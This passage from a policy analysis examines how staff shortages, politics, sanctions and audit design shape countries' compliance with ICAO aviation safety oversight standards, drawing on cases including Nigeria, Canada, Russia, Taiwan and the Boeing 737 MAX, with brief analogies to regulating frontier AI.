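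## How shortages of staff, money and skill hold countries back

ICAO considers staff shortages the main obstacle to effective safety oversight. This would help explain why a country's laws tend to improve before its inspections do. A parliament can borrow much of an aviation law from another country, and once the law is passed, it only needs occasional amendments. But a regulator has to keep inspecting airlines year after year, with staff who know enough to notice what an airline is doing wrong.

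Borrowing regulations seems to help, since ICAO found that legal scores had improved among states that adopted or adapted them from other sources. But a third of ICAO's members lack thorough procedures for amending their aviation rules on time, partly because they have too few people qualified to draft them. Drafting needs experts too, but far fewer than inspection does, because one new regulation applies to every airline in the country, whereas an inspector's visit deals with only one.

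### Which inspectors are missing

ICAO reports staffing, training and inspection problems separately for several parts of aviation. The table shows the share of states with each problem from 2022 to 2024.

| Audit area | Too few qualified staff | Inspector training not fully carried out | Incomplete surveillance programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerodromes | 63% | 75% | about 60% |
| Aircraft operations | nearly half | more than 55% | 45% |
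| Airworthiness | no figure | about 60% | nearly half |

Aerodromes are worst in every column, as one would expect if staff shortages lead to weak surveillance. But this compares only three areas, and ICAO does not report whether the states that lack inspectors are the same ones that fail to inspect. In personnel licensing, however, half of states have no effective process for approving the courses that train new pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, and ICAO attributes this mainly to a lack of inspectors capable of reviewing the courses.

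Training is even rarer in accident investigation, where fewer than 25% of states have a proper programme for their investigators. ICAO blames small budgets and authorities that arrange courses ad hoc instead of planning them. 60% of states also lack a sufficiently detailed method for working out how many investigators they need, which must make it harder to ask a finance ministry for more.

Airworthiness has the highest average score of any audit area, even though only 40% of states train their airworthiness inspectors properly, a share that has not improved significantly in recent years. One likely reason is that an experienced engineer can count as untrained if the regulator has no training plans or records to show. The training figures therefore probably overstate how many inspectors are incompetent, though not how many regulators are disorganised. A missing training programme also affects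 only a few of the many questions on airworthiness, so it does little to lower the score.

### Pay and turnover

*Disappearing Act* (Pierobon, 2014), an article in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reports that regulators compete with airlines for experienced people but mostly pay inspectors on civil-service scales, well below private-sector salaries. The United States told ICAO's members in a 2013 paper that regulators also lose inspectors to better-paid posts at other regulators in the same region, and to early retirement rules. A decade later, ICAO still named high pay in industry and at other state bodies as an obstacle to recruitment.

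Higher pay would not solve every staffing problem. A former Alitalia manager told Pierobon that flight operations inspectors usually do not fly, which puts off some pilots. Silvano Manera, a former head of Italy's aviation authority, pointed out that even highly skilled recruits often need training, because inspectors need skills that people do not learn in the private sector.

Because inspectors need this training, turnover leaves a regulator with fewer qualified staff. Suppose a regulator has 20 inspector posts, recruits take two years to qualify, and four qualified inspectors leave each year. Even if the regulator replaces them immediately, eight of its 20 inspectors will always be trainees. If only two left each year, it would have 16 qualified inspectors instead of 12, without adding any posts. The regulator also pays for the training, while the airline that later hires the inspector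 gets much of the benefit. Turnover may be one reason why better staffing scores have so far led to little improvement in surveillance, since a government can improve its training programme and still keep losing the people who complete it.

Some governments have changed how they employ inspectors. Singapore made its regulator a statutory body in 1984, which freed it from government pay scales. The regulator told the magazine *Orient Aviation* that it can therefore offer more competitive salaries. Alan Foo, who works there, suggested that other countries could pay for this through passenger charges or certification fees. Singapore's audit results are excellent, but it is also rich and has a major international airport, so it is hard to tell how much the pay reform contributed. Manera proposed hiring industry staff part-time. That would be cheaper and would keep their knowledge current, but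 some would be inspecting their employer's competitors.

### Countries with little air traffic

Small countries would struggle to staff a regulator even if they could match airline salaries. A regulator needs specialists in aircraft maintenance, flight operations, licensing, aerodromes and air navigation, however few aircraft the country has. A state that delegates all its accident investigations still needs an investigation authority, for which ICAO suggests a skeleton staff of one to three people.

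Suppose the smallest workable regulator has 12 employees and costs $1.2 million a year. In a country with 200,000 air passengers a year, that is $6 per passenger. A country with 20 million passengers might need ten times as many staff but would pay only 60 cents per passenger. The small country can delegate some of the work to a regional body, but it remains legally responsible and must employ people who can deal with that body.

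ICAO found that 35% of states had no effective way to ensure that their oversight authorities had enough money. When people fly less, as they did during the pandemic, regulators receive less from passenger charges, but their basic costs stay much the same.

For frontier AI, pay would probably be a bigger problem than a country's size. Most of the leading developers work in countries that are large or rich enough to afford a regulator. But those regulators would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, and AI companies can outbid almost any civil service.

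### Do better-run governments get higher scores?

If results in ICAO's audits depend on administrative capacity, well-run governments should do better. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026) tested this using two of the World Bank's governance indicators. Government effectiveness covers the quality of public services and the civil service, and how well a government makes and carries out policy. Regulatory quality covers a government's ability to make and apply sound rules for private business. Both indicators combine surveys and expert ratings, so they measure what people think of a government.

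The study found evidence of a link between governance and audit scores, particularly for government effectiveness. It used structural equation modelling, which estimates relationships between things that cannot be measured directly. The first step, confirmatory factor analysis, tests whether the ratings behind each indicator vary together closely enough to reflect a single underlying quality. The model then estimates how strongly each quality is related to a state's audit score, controlling for the other.

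It is less certain that government effectiveness in particular is responsible. Devpolicy Blog's *The road to improvement* (2024) describes a study of 176 countries in which all six World Bank governance indicators were closely correlated. When two indicators rise and fall together, few countries differ enough between them to separate their effects, and a small change in the data can make one look more important and the other less. The safer conclusion is that generally well-governed countries tend to score higher.

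The model also does not prove that better government causes better oversight. The researcher assumes the direction of influence in advance, and the data can fit that assumption without confirming it. Wealth could explain both, since rich countries tend to have more effective governments and can pay inspectors more. An efficient civil service may also be better at preparing for audits.

Much of the variation must also come from something other than general governance, because scores change too much between audits. ICAO compared consecutive audits of the same states from 2014 to 2024. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of almost 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. The quality of a whole government seldom changes that much in a few years. Changes in the regulator, in how well officials prepared for the audit, or in the checklist are more plausible causes.

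An older study, *Conforming with ICAO safety oversight standards* (Button, Clarke and colleagues, 2004), used an econometric model to examine what influences whether countries meet ICAO's standards. It used a different measure of compliance, taken from the US programme for assessing foreign regulators, which rates each country as either compliant or not. This measure cannot distinguish an excellent regulator from one that barely passes. The programme also covers only countries with air services involving the United States, so the analysis leaves out many of the small states where shortages are probably worst. Like the 2026 study, the 2004 study is better suited to finding associations than to establishing causes.

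### Nigeria and Uganda

Nigeria scored 67.1% in 2016, as BusinessDay (2023) reported, and 70.12% in 2023. A validation mission in April 2026 gave it 91.45%, according to the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *Nigeria Records 91.4% in Aviation Safety Rating as ICAO Concludes ICVM Audit* (2026), but ICAO's headquarters had yet to confirm the result. Nigeria's State House puts the West African average at 61.1%.

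After the 2023 audit, Nigerian officials analysed the root causes of the findings and wrote corrective action plans, with help from a regional safety body's experts before and during the mission. allAfrica's *Faan to Keep Momentum After Nigeria's Record Aviation Safety Score* (2026) reports especially large gains at airports, where the score rose from 57.5% to a preliminary 95.16%. The new score implies that about six unsatisfactory answers remain, down from 53 in 2023. The airport authority credits investment in infrastructure, staff training, better documentation and stronger oversight. All five international airports now have safety certificates for the first time.

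Fabio Rabbani, who directs ICAO's work on capacity development, has also praised the regulator for putting staff training first, according to the Nigeria Civil Aviation Authority's *ICAO Director, Fabio Rabbani, Hails NCAA for Professionalizing Workforce* (2026). This fits the explanation based on staff and skills, though ICAO is a partner in the training and therefore not a neutral judge.

Nigeria is poor per head, but it has more than 200 million people and a sizeable aviation industry, so it can spread the cost of a regulator over far more passengers than a Pacific island can. Its new score of 91.45% is also probably somewhat too high, because it comes from a validation mission and a full audit might find new problems.

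Still, Nigeria gained three points in seven years and then 21 in less than three years, which a sudden increase in national wealth cannot explain. It seems the government could fix many of the problems the auditors found once it made them a priority and had some help.

Uganda is also an exception, though its score is well below Nigeria's. It is one of the world's poorer countries and has much less air traffic than Nigeria, but the Ugandan outlet The Independent (2023) reported that its preliminary score in September 2023 was 72.17%. That is above the average for its region and two points higher than New Zealand's score in 2025. A poor country can evidently have a regulator that is average by world standards.

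### Canada

Canada, which hosts ICAO's headquarters, scored 95% in its 2005 ICAO safety audit and 65.1% in 2023 (Transport Canada, *Deputy Minister's appearance at the Committee of the Whole*, 2025). ICAO found gaps in the country's regulations and oversight processes, but no significant safety concern. The largest falls were in aircraft operations, airports and air navigation (Reynolds, *Flight safety in Canada is plummeting, a confidential UN agency report finds*, 2023). Changes to the audit checklist probably explain only part of the decline, since the United States lost two points between its audits in 2007 and 2024.

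Canada's regulator had been short of inspectors long before the audit. Pierobon reports that about 100 of its 880 inspector posts, or 11%, were vacant in late 2012. An earlier national audit had found that the regulator inspected only 67% of airlines, maintenance companies and large airports on schedule in 2010–2011. If the vacancy rate was similar then, it can hardly explain why a third of the inspections were late or missing. ATAC, an association of Canadian airlines, argues that the oversight budget failed to keep up with 20 years of growth in air traffic. Its members had an interest in blaming the regulator rather than themselves, but the vacancies and late inspections make the argument credible.

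Some of the low marks may instead reflect Canadian practices that differ from ICAO's standards. In a statement published by openparliament.ca, the government said it was pressing for international standards to reflect "Canada's domestic reality". Despite the low score, Canadian airlines had only nine accidents in 2024, none of them fatal. Transport Canada has since set up a branch that will focus partly on compliance with ICAO standards, which suggests that it had given compliance too little attention.

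Nigeria has achieved a better audit result than Canada with far less money per head, and Canada could have afforded to do better. National income can therefore matter less than how much a government spends on its regulator and how much it cares about the audit. Income probably matters most for small, poor countries, which may be unable to pay for a complete regulator even if they make it a priority.

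Shortages explain weak enforcement less well than they explain weak surveillance. About 40% of states have no working procedures for graduated penalties, such as fines, restrictions and suspensions, against airlines that do not fix known problems in time. Writing such a procedure is a single task, like writing a regulation, and imposing a fine usually takes fewer people than discovering the violation. Some regulators may lack the lawyers to defend a suspension in court, but others probably have the staff to act and hold back for political reasons.

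## How politics and isolation affect compliance

A regulator that has inspectors but does not send them needs a different remedy from one that has none. *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security* (Aquilina, 2024) cites air law scholar Paul Stephen Dempsey's warning that economic pressure cannot make a state comply if it lacks the means. ICAO's procedure for serious shortcomings accounts for this by having the Secretary General first work with the state and offer help. The Secretary General reports the state to the ICAO Council only if it refuses to cooperate or the help fails.

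Audit scores do not distinguish between inability and unwillingness to comply. A missing inspection lowers the score by the same amount whether the inspector's post is vacant or a minister ordered the inspector not to carry it out. Some of the most serious breaches hardly affect the score, and some countries have no score.

### Russia's leased aircraft

When Western governments imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian airlines had 745 aircraft on Bermuda's register and another 36 on Ireland's, according to Meduza's *Russian airlines resolve dual registration issue for over 300 aircraft* (2025). Irish leasing companies owned 515 of the airlines' aircraft, worth about $10 billion. Registration matters because the country of registry issues an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in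 two countries at once.

The sanctions gave most leasing companies until 28 March to cut ties with Russian airlines. Reuters described lenders trying frantically to seize their aircraft abroad. Bermuda's regulator suspended the certificates of airworthiness because the sanctions had made it hard to ensure that the aircraft stayed airworthy, FlightGlobal reported.

The ICAO Council's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022) reports that on 19 March the Russian government adopted Decree 411, which allowed airlines to put aircraft leased from "unfriendly" countries on the Russian register without proof that they had been removed from the foreign register. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told the upper house of parliament that Russia had already transferred almost 800 aircraft and "would remain without aviation" if it gave them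 back.

Russia was quite capable of following the rule. It scored 80.69% in its last full audit, in 2014–2015, which is 12 points above the 2024 world average. It broke the rule when obeying it would have meant losing much of the country's airline fleet.

ICAO reacted fairly quickly, demanding evidence on 28 March that the aircraft had left their foreign registers. Russia supplied none, and on 15 June ICAO notified its members of a significant safety concern (its warning of a serious and immediate risk). A week later a majority of the Council found that Russia had broken the Convention's articles on registration and airworthiness. The warning became public in September, after a 90-day deadline. In October the Assembly, where every member state has a vote, condemned the practice as a serious threat to safety (ICAO, *Resolution Adopted at the 41st Session of the Assembly*, 2023). Meanwhile,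 Russian airlines flew aircraft with suspended certificates to Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, which evidently let them land.

This barely affected Russia's score. The Insider reported that ICAO had lowered Russia's airworthiness score to 77.4%, still above the 75% that ICAO then asked of every state. Even a breach involving hundreds of airliners may cause a state to fail only a question or two on the checklist.

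Russia quoted the 77.4% in its own defence. It argued in *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) that the warning was political, that ICAO had issued it without visiting, and that thousands of aircraft on the Russian register had no second registration. The last point is fair, since the public warning covers Russian airworthiness as a whole. Some of the 19 governments that brought the case to the Council had also imposed the sanctions, but whatever their motives, the aircraft at issue were on two registers. A visit would have added little because the decree was public and the minister had described the transfers to parliament.

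ICAO had few ways to force a change. The Convention's strongest penalties are suspending a state's vote and closing other members' airspace to an airline, and both require another state to start a formal dispute. According to Aquilina, no state has ever filed one over failure to meet the standards in the annexes. Aquilina proposes letting the Secretary General bring such cases, which would require amending the Convention. An amendment needs ratification by at least two thirds of the members and normally binds only those that ratify it. A government in Russia's position would presumably decline to ratify. In September 2026 the head of Russia's regulator, Dmitry Yadrov, was asked whether ICAO could close the skies over Russia, and replied that it could only make recommendations (Vesti.az's *Росавиация* (2026)).

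Russia did face diplomatic consequences. It lost its seat on the ICAO Council in 2022, and FlightGlobal reported that Russia's regulator called the vote "political and temporary". Russia failed to win the seat back in 2025, and ch-aviation's *Russia fails in ICAO bid to ease Western sanctions* reports that that year's Assembly did not support its request for sanctions relief.

The number of doubly registered aircraft has nevertheless fallen, mainly because Russian airlines have been buying them through settlements with foreign owners and insurers. The airlines had removed 365 from Bermuda's register by January 2025, and www1.ru's *Russian airlines removed 43 aircraft from the Bermuda registry in 2025* (2026) reports 43 more. That would leave roughly 260. Double registration had hindered international flights, so the airlines had a commercial reason to settle, largely unrelated to ICAO's disapproval.

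Governments can also endanger flights in ways unrelated to supervising airlines. In 2025 the Assembly condemned Russia for interfering with satellite navigation. Lithuania said it was recording hundreds of incidents a week, at nearly 20 times the intensity of a year earlier, according to Reuters' *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025). An audit of how a regulator licenses pilots is unlikely to detect military jamming.

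### Iran, North Korea and Taiwan

Sanctions can also leave a government less able to comply. Iran has had trouble buying Western aircraft and parts for most of the time since its 1979 revolution. After the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran Air ordered about 180 jets from Airbus and Boeing, but it had received only three when the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iranian airlines therefore fly unusually old aircraft, and they have a poor accident record. Crashes killed 168 people in 2009, more than 70 in 2011 and 66 in 2018.

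It is hard to say how many of these deaths sanctions caused. The aircraft in the 2009 crash was a Russian-built Tupolev, and investigators of the 2018 crash mainly blamed the crew for descending too low over mountains. Old aircraft and scarce parts make flying riskier, but so do poor training and weak supervision, which Iran could improve without American permission.

Sanctions do not stop a country from taking part in the audits either. ICAO scheduled a validation mission to Iran for May 2026, so Iran had apparently been working through earlier audit findings. A regulator can score well in an audit even if the airlines it supervises have trouble getting spare parts.

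North Korea's 84.25% for aerodromes suggests the same, but that result is from 2008, before the UN imposed its toughest sanctions on the country in 2016 and 2017. Its airline, Air Koryo, has had no fatal crash since 1983, but it flies so little that this is weak evidence of safety. The average among ICAO members is 2.0 accidents per million departures, according to the Russian paper. At that rate, an airline with 2,000 departures a year would have an average of one accident every 250 years. Four decades without a fatal crash would be likely even if Air Koryo were several times as dangerous as average.

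North Korea also breaks rules that it could follow. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* reports that the 2025 Assembly condemned both North Korea and Russia for interfering with satellite navigation.

Taiwan is isolated in a different way. It has been outside ICAO since the 1970s, so it has no vote on the standards and no audit score. *Review of Taiwan's Aviation Safety Management* (Lin, Lin and Huang, 2019) reports that it follows the standards anyway. In 2004, two years before ICAO published its first manual on safety management, Taiwan's regulator gave airlines guidance on safety management systems, which are companies' procedures for finding and controlling their own risks. Taiwan made the systems compulsory in 2008, shortly after ICAO did.

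Taiwan's regulator also seems willing to restrict airlines, the area in which many ICAO members are weakest. In March 2017, after faults increased in one airline's eight ageing MD-80 series jets, the regulator capped the fleet's total flying at 1,300 hours a month to leave more time for maintenance. It raised the cap to 1,470 hours in May and June, then cut it to 1,350 when faults increased again.

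Taiwan has had serious accidents too. Two TransAsia Airways turboprops crashed within eight months in 2014 and 2015, killing 91 people, and investigators found serious failings by both crews. The regulator then inspected the airline in depth, put inspectors in its cockpits more often and changed how it checked crew discipline at every airline. Lin and colleagues report that Taiwan's accident rates have declined over two decades, but their figures come from the regulator, which ICAO has not audited.

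Taiwan, unlike Iran, has normal trade. It buys Western aircraft and parts, and it modelled its inspections on the American system. In 2017 its largest airline ranked seventh in the world for international cargo, and such an airline needs foreign governments to trust its regulator, whether or not that regulator belongs to ICAO. So a country excluded from ICAO has no audit score, but its flying need not become less safe. Losing access to the market for parts can make flying more dangerous even if the country's score doesn't fall. With only three countries to compare, this explanation is plausible but not established.

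Russia's experience since 2022 gives some support to the idea that a shortage of parts first reduces the number of usable aircraft, provided that someone strictly grounds the unusable ones. Russian airlines now obtain parts for more than 700 jets, mostly Airbus and Boeing, through indirect import routes, according to Reuters' *Russia asks UN aviation agency ICAO to ease sanctions over safety concerns* (2025). By October 2026, nearly a fifth of the largest airlines' aircraft were on the ground, double the normal rate, and Moscow had proposed hiring Vietnamese aircraft with their crews (Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026)).

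It is too early to say whether more Russian aircraft are crashing. The government reports 1.6 accidents per million departures for 2020 to 2024, below the ICAO average. But two of those five years came before the sanctions, and Russia published the figure while asking ICAO to change its policy on safety warnings. The government chose to break the rules in 2022, but over time it may struggle to follow them even if it wants to.

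### States that ICAO has not audited, and states that postpone

ICAO has never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen have had long civil wars, and the other three are small island countries with little aviation. ICAO has audited Afghanistan and Iraq only from documents. Afghanistan scored 16.13% for aerodromes in 2019, but auditors who cannot interview inspectors or watch them work have less evidence, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

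The world average of 68.67% leaves out 34 states. Including them would lower it to 56.6% if they all scored zero, or raise it to 74.2% if they all had perfect scores, but both cases are extremely unlikely. If they averaged 50%, the world average would be 65.4%, about three points lower than the published one.

The 34 states missing from the world average are probably a mixture of very good and very bad performers. Of the 12 Asian and Pacific states whose aerodrome scores are more than 15 years old, six, including Japan and South Korea, score above 80%, and five, all small island countries, score below 25%. The 12 average 53%, compared with 67% for the 24 states with newer results. ICAO seems to go a long time without auditing a country either because it expects few problems there or because the country has so little air traffic. If the 34 missing states are similar to these 12, the world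 average is too high, but only by a few points.

Other governments delay their audits. ICAO granted ten postponements between 2022 and 2024 and called this a significant increase. Governments put off seven of the 26 visits planned for 2025: audits of Bahrain, Cameroon, Eritrea, Lesotho and the Philippines, and validation missions to Canada and Uganda. Bahrain then postponed its new date in 2026 as well.

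ICAO's lists do not include governments' reasons for postponing, some of which were probably good. But repeat audits often lower a state's score, and postponing one keeps the old score in place. Postponing a validation mission, however, delays credit for any corrections the state has made. Canada, which scored 65.1%, gains no points by waiting until December 2026 for its mission, unless it needs the time to finish its corrections.

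The five postponed audits have little effect on the world average. If each would have lowered the country's score by ten points, the average would be only 0.3 points too high. The individual scores are more misleading, because another government looking up one of these countries sees an old percentage and may not know that the country has postponed a new audit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017.

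The FAA relies on manufacturers' employees to do much of its certification work. Under a 2009 arrangement with the FAA, Boeing chose and managed the employees who acted for the regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on these employees.

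The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives was harsher. Its final report, in 2020, called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. China, the European Union and many others then grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

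Closeness to industry was only one cause of the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Congress had also encouraged the agency to delegate more, and the FAA had trouble matching the company's technical expertise. A regulator in this position is partly unable to check the manufacturer and partly unwilling to obstruct it, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes.

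The US score throughout this period was about 91%, one of the better results in the world. It came from a 2007 audit, two years before the arrangement with Boeing and ten years before the FAA certified the aircraft, so it could not have reflected either.

A more recent audit might not have helped much. ICAO asks whether regulators supervise the people to whom they delegate work, and it found that slightly under half of states had no effective process for this in airworthiness. But the FAA had procedures, trained staff and plenty of records. Auditors who each cover about seven questions a day would have been unlikely to pick out MCAS among thousands of certification documents and realise that the FAA did not understand it, or to learn that a manager had overruled an engineer.

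The consequences spread abroad through mutual recognition of approvals. Indonesia and Ethiopia had relied largely on the FAA's judgement of the design, as most countries do with American aircraft. Governments that relied on another country's approval of a frontier AI model would face a similar risk, especially if the developer were important to the approving country's economy and knew far more about the model than its regulator did.

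### What an audit can detect

The table sets out how each of these situations would probably look to an ICAO auditor.

| Cause | Cannot or will not comply? | What the auditor would see | Can an audit detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable state's interests change (Russia) | Will not | Sound laws and trained staff, until the government overrides them | Not in advance, but quickly afterwards if the breach is public |
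| Sanctions cut a state off from parts (Iran, North Korea) | Partly cannot | A regulator that may be in good order, supervising airlines with old aircraft | Weak inspections, yes; the shortage of parts, only indirectly |
| A territory is outside ICAO (Taiwan) | Neither, as far as is known | Nothing, because ICAO does not audit it | No |
| A state is unaudited or postpones (Somalia, Bahrain) | Could be either | No evidence, or an old score | Only once the visit takes place |
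| A strong regulator is too close to industry (United States) | Some of both | Complete procedures, qualified staff and good records | Missing supervision of delegated work, yes; deference to a company, rarely |

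## What audits, published scores and safety warnings achieved

An audit helps only if the government fixes the problems it finds, and ICAO cannot order a government to do so. ICAO can report the problems to that government, other governments and the public. It has redesigned its audits several times since the 1990s, mostly to make shortcomings harder to overlook or hide. There is good evidence that some of these designs changed governments' behaviour, but little evidence that others did.

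### Voluntary visits and compulsory audits

Governments knew about poor implementation long before ICAO checked it. *The Legitimacy of the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight Audit* (Detra, 2006) notes that the ICAO Assembly was already complaining in 1956 about how states reported their differences from the standards. ICAO acted only after the United States had begun assessing foreign regulators, which many governments thought an international body should do instead. ICAO's first programme started in March 1996 and sent experts to states that volunteered. Contributions from member states paid for the visits, and ICAO kept the results confidential.

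It is hard to tell whether these visits improved anything. A government that volunteers for an assessment probably means to improve anyway, and the assessments were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether it did. But the first 45 visits did help convince governments that the problem was serious. In November 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities discussed the results in Montreal, concluded that many states were struggling despite their best efforts, and recommended compulsory audits for every member.

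ICAO's mandatory audits began in January 1999. Each state still had to sign a memorandum letting the auditors in, but almost all did. Blumenkron (2009), in *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization's Universal Safety Oversight*, reports that ICAO had audited 180 states, or 97% of its members, by August 2001. A voluntary programme would probably never have reached the governments with the most to hide. The auditors found, for example, that some regulators issued airlines' operating certificates almost on demand.

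ICAO then sent follow-up missions to check what states had corrected. Across 152 states, the share of requirements not effectively implemented fell by more than half within a few years, from 29.3% in the first audits to 13.3% by July 2004. By comparison, the world average score rose by only six points in the decade to 2024.

Some of this improvement may have been easy or temporary. The audits covered only pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and the follow-up missions concentrated on problems that governments knew ICAO would ask about again. Qualified staff and surveillance remained the weakest areas. About 24% of states made too little progress, which ICAO blamed mainly on a lack of resources and, in very few cases, on a lack of political will. Still, economic growth and better aircraft can't easily explain so many corrections in so short a time, so these corrections are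 probably the best evidence that ICAO's audits changed what governments did.

In 2005 ICAO extended the audits to all the safety-related annexes. By April 2008 it had audited 90 states this way and found that they had not effectively implemented 41.6% of what it checked. Blumenkron warns against comparing this with the earlier 13.3%, because the new audits covered far more. The figure may be high because governments had fixed only what the first auditors asked about, though the new questions may also have been harder.

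There is little direct evidence of what the wider audits changed, because ICAO planned no follow-up missions for that round. The equivalent world figure for 2014 was 37.5%, about four points better than in 2008, but the two figures cover different sets of states.

### Publishing the results

Governments disagreed about publishing audit findings from the start. In 1998, 53 African states asked for compulsory audits with confidential findings, while European and North American governments wanted ICAO to disclose more. The Assembly settled on "greater transparency" without saying how much. In 2002, ICAO put audit summaries on a restricted website for governments, and after a 2004 decision it gave every government the full reports.

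ICAO needed each state's consent to publish its audit results to the public. In March 2006 the heads of aviation authorities set a deadline of 23 March 2008, after which ICAO would name any state that had not agreed. Detra counted 77 consenting states in 2006. Five days after the deadline, ICAO named the six that had still not consented: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. By mid-July every state that ICAO had audited had consented.

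Governments evidently dislike appearing on a short list of holdouts, but agreeing to release their audit results committed them to little, because they could choose how much to release. AeroSafety World (2008), a magazine for aviation safety professionals, reported that 14 states had posted their full reports from the round of audits then under way, which averaged 152 pages. Another 14 had posted only a one-page chart grading each critical element from 1 to 10, and 47 more had agreed to release only the chart. Nearly twenty of the states that chose the chart, including France and the United Kingdom, had published a full report in the previous round. But a few states, such as Indonesia and Jordan, published a full report after releasing nothing before.

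The threat of exposure may also have brought more states into the audits. In 2005 the ICAO Council approved a procedure for reporting persistent offenders to all members, and wrote to governments that had not submitted a corrective action plan or received a follow-up mission. In 2006 ICAO listed 26 states that had not been audited, had not sent a plan or had not had a follow-up mission. By July 2008 it had audited 15 of them and scheduled two more for that autumn.

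Blumenkron credits the procedure with this improvement. The procedure probably helped, but Liberia and Sierra Leone were also emerging from civil wars, and Djibouti and Swaziland had asked ICAO for help. Andorra was on the list only because it had no civil aviation for a follow-up mission to inspect. ICAO was also starting a new round of audits that would have reached many of these countries anyway.

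It is much less clear whether publication led states to oversee aviation better. Blumenkron argues that it did, but the large improvement between the first audits and the follow-up missions was complete by July 2004. Until then, other governments could read only summaries and the public could see very little. The accident figures in the thesis also cover a period before ICAO published the results. Between the late 1990s and 2000–2004, the rate of fatal accidents on scheduled flights fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million departures worldwide but rose from 3.6 to 5.0 in Africa.

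After 2008, the results for every audited state were published, so there were no states with confidential results left for comparison. Published results also help other governments decide whose airlines to restrict, which makes it hard to separate the effect of embarrassment from the effect of fear of losing routes.

Officials at least pay attention to the scores. When Nigeria's score improved in 2026, its airports authority pointed out that the country was now above the world average and in line for an ICAO award (Omobola, 2026).

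### Safety warnings

Significant safety concerns, ICAO's warnings of serious and immediate risk, date from November 2006. Under the original procedure, ICAO notified the state within 15 days of the end of the audit visit and set a deadline to correct the problem. If the state missed the deadline, ICAO told all other governments through its restricted website. Later rules made unresolved warnings public.

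In April 2008 six states had unresolved concerns and ICAO had just notified two more of theirs. Together they made up about one in eleven of the 90 states audited by then, not counting any that had already resolved a concern. Figures for later years, and for how long states take to clear a warning, are scarce, but individual cases vary widely. Thailand's public warning lasted from June 2015 to October 2017. Russia's, over aircraft registered in two countries, had lasted more than three years when the government protested against it at the 2025 Assembly. Nigeria cleared a concern within about seven months in 2026.

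The public cases probably give too pessimistic a picture. ICAO has no reason to publish a warning if a state corrects the problem before the deadline, so the public cases are those that private pressure failed to resolve. A complete list would presumably include many cases that were resolved sooner.

A closed warning shows more clearly than a score that a regulator changed something, because ICAO closes a warning only after checking that the state has dealt with a specific danger. A regulator that had certified an airline without proper checks, for instance, might have to redo the certification or withdraw the certificate. These changes may not improve the regulator's other work. Warnings also have little force when a government would have to give up a great deal to comply, as Russia would have in 2022.

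### Continuous monitoring and repeat audits

In January 2013 ICAO stopped auditing every state in a fixed cycle. It now chooses each year's visits partly by risk and collects information online between them. ICAO compared successive audits from 2014 to 2024 and found that 50 scores rose, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15.34. Overall, scores rose by an average of 4.94 points, which ICAO presents as a sign that the audits improve oversight.

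A few very large rises produced most of that average. The table groups all 89 cases by size.

| Change in score between audits | Cases |
|---|---|
| Fell by 35 points or more | 2 |
| Fell by 15 to 34 points | 19 |
| Fell by less than 15 points | 18 |
| Rose by less than 15 points | 24 |
| Rose by 15 to 34 points | 15 |
| Rose by 35 points or more | 11 |

The median change was a rise of at most about four points. The 11 largest rises add up to at least 445 points, slightly more than the net gain of about 440 points for all 89 cases, so without them the average change would be roughly zero. Excluding only the best results would bias the average, but if the two largest falls are also excluded, the average rise is still at most about one point. More than half of the scores rose or fell by at least 15 points, but apart from the largest rises, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

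Part of the average rise could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more normal one. Suppose a regulator deserves 65% but could score anything from 55% to 75%, depending on the auditors and its own preparation. If it gets 55%, its next score will probably be higher even if it does nothing. A low score is one of ICAO's reasons for going back to a country, so the comparison probably includes too many states that were unlucky the first time. If ICAO revisited lucky and unlucky states equally often, falls in the first group would offset rises in the second.

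The choice of states matters in other ways. ICAO left out every state with only one audit in the period, and states that postponed an audit because they expected a bad result would be missing too. But ICAO also considers slow progress in correcting earlier findings when choosing states, which would bring in states that are unlikely to improve. These biases would shift the results in different directions, and nobody seems to have measured them.

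Changes to the checklist make the comparison even less reliable. The 2020 edition lowered scores slightly on average, so if ICAO did not adjust for it, ICAO understated the improvement. A state that lost more from the new questions, as Thailand did, could appear to have got worse.

Even a perfectly measured rise in a country's score would not show that the audits caused it, because years pass between audits, and in that time the country may get a new government, a larger budget or foreign help. Scores fell by at least 15 points in 21 of the 89 cases, nearly a quarter, so a good score often doesn't last.

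### Nigeria's validation mission

Nigeria is one of the best recent examples of a government responding to an audit. Its ICAO audit score rose from about 70% in 2023 to a preliminary 91.45% after a validation mission in April 2026. ICAO's headquarters then had to check the score, but officials were quoting 91.30% by November, so the checks seem to have changed it very little.

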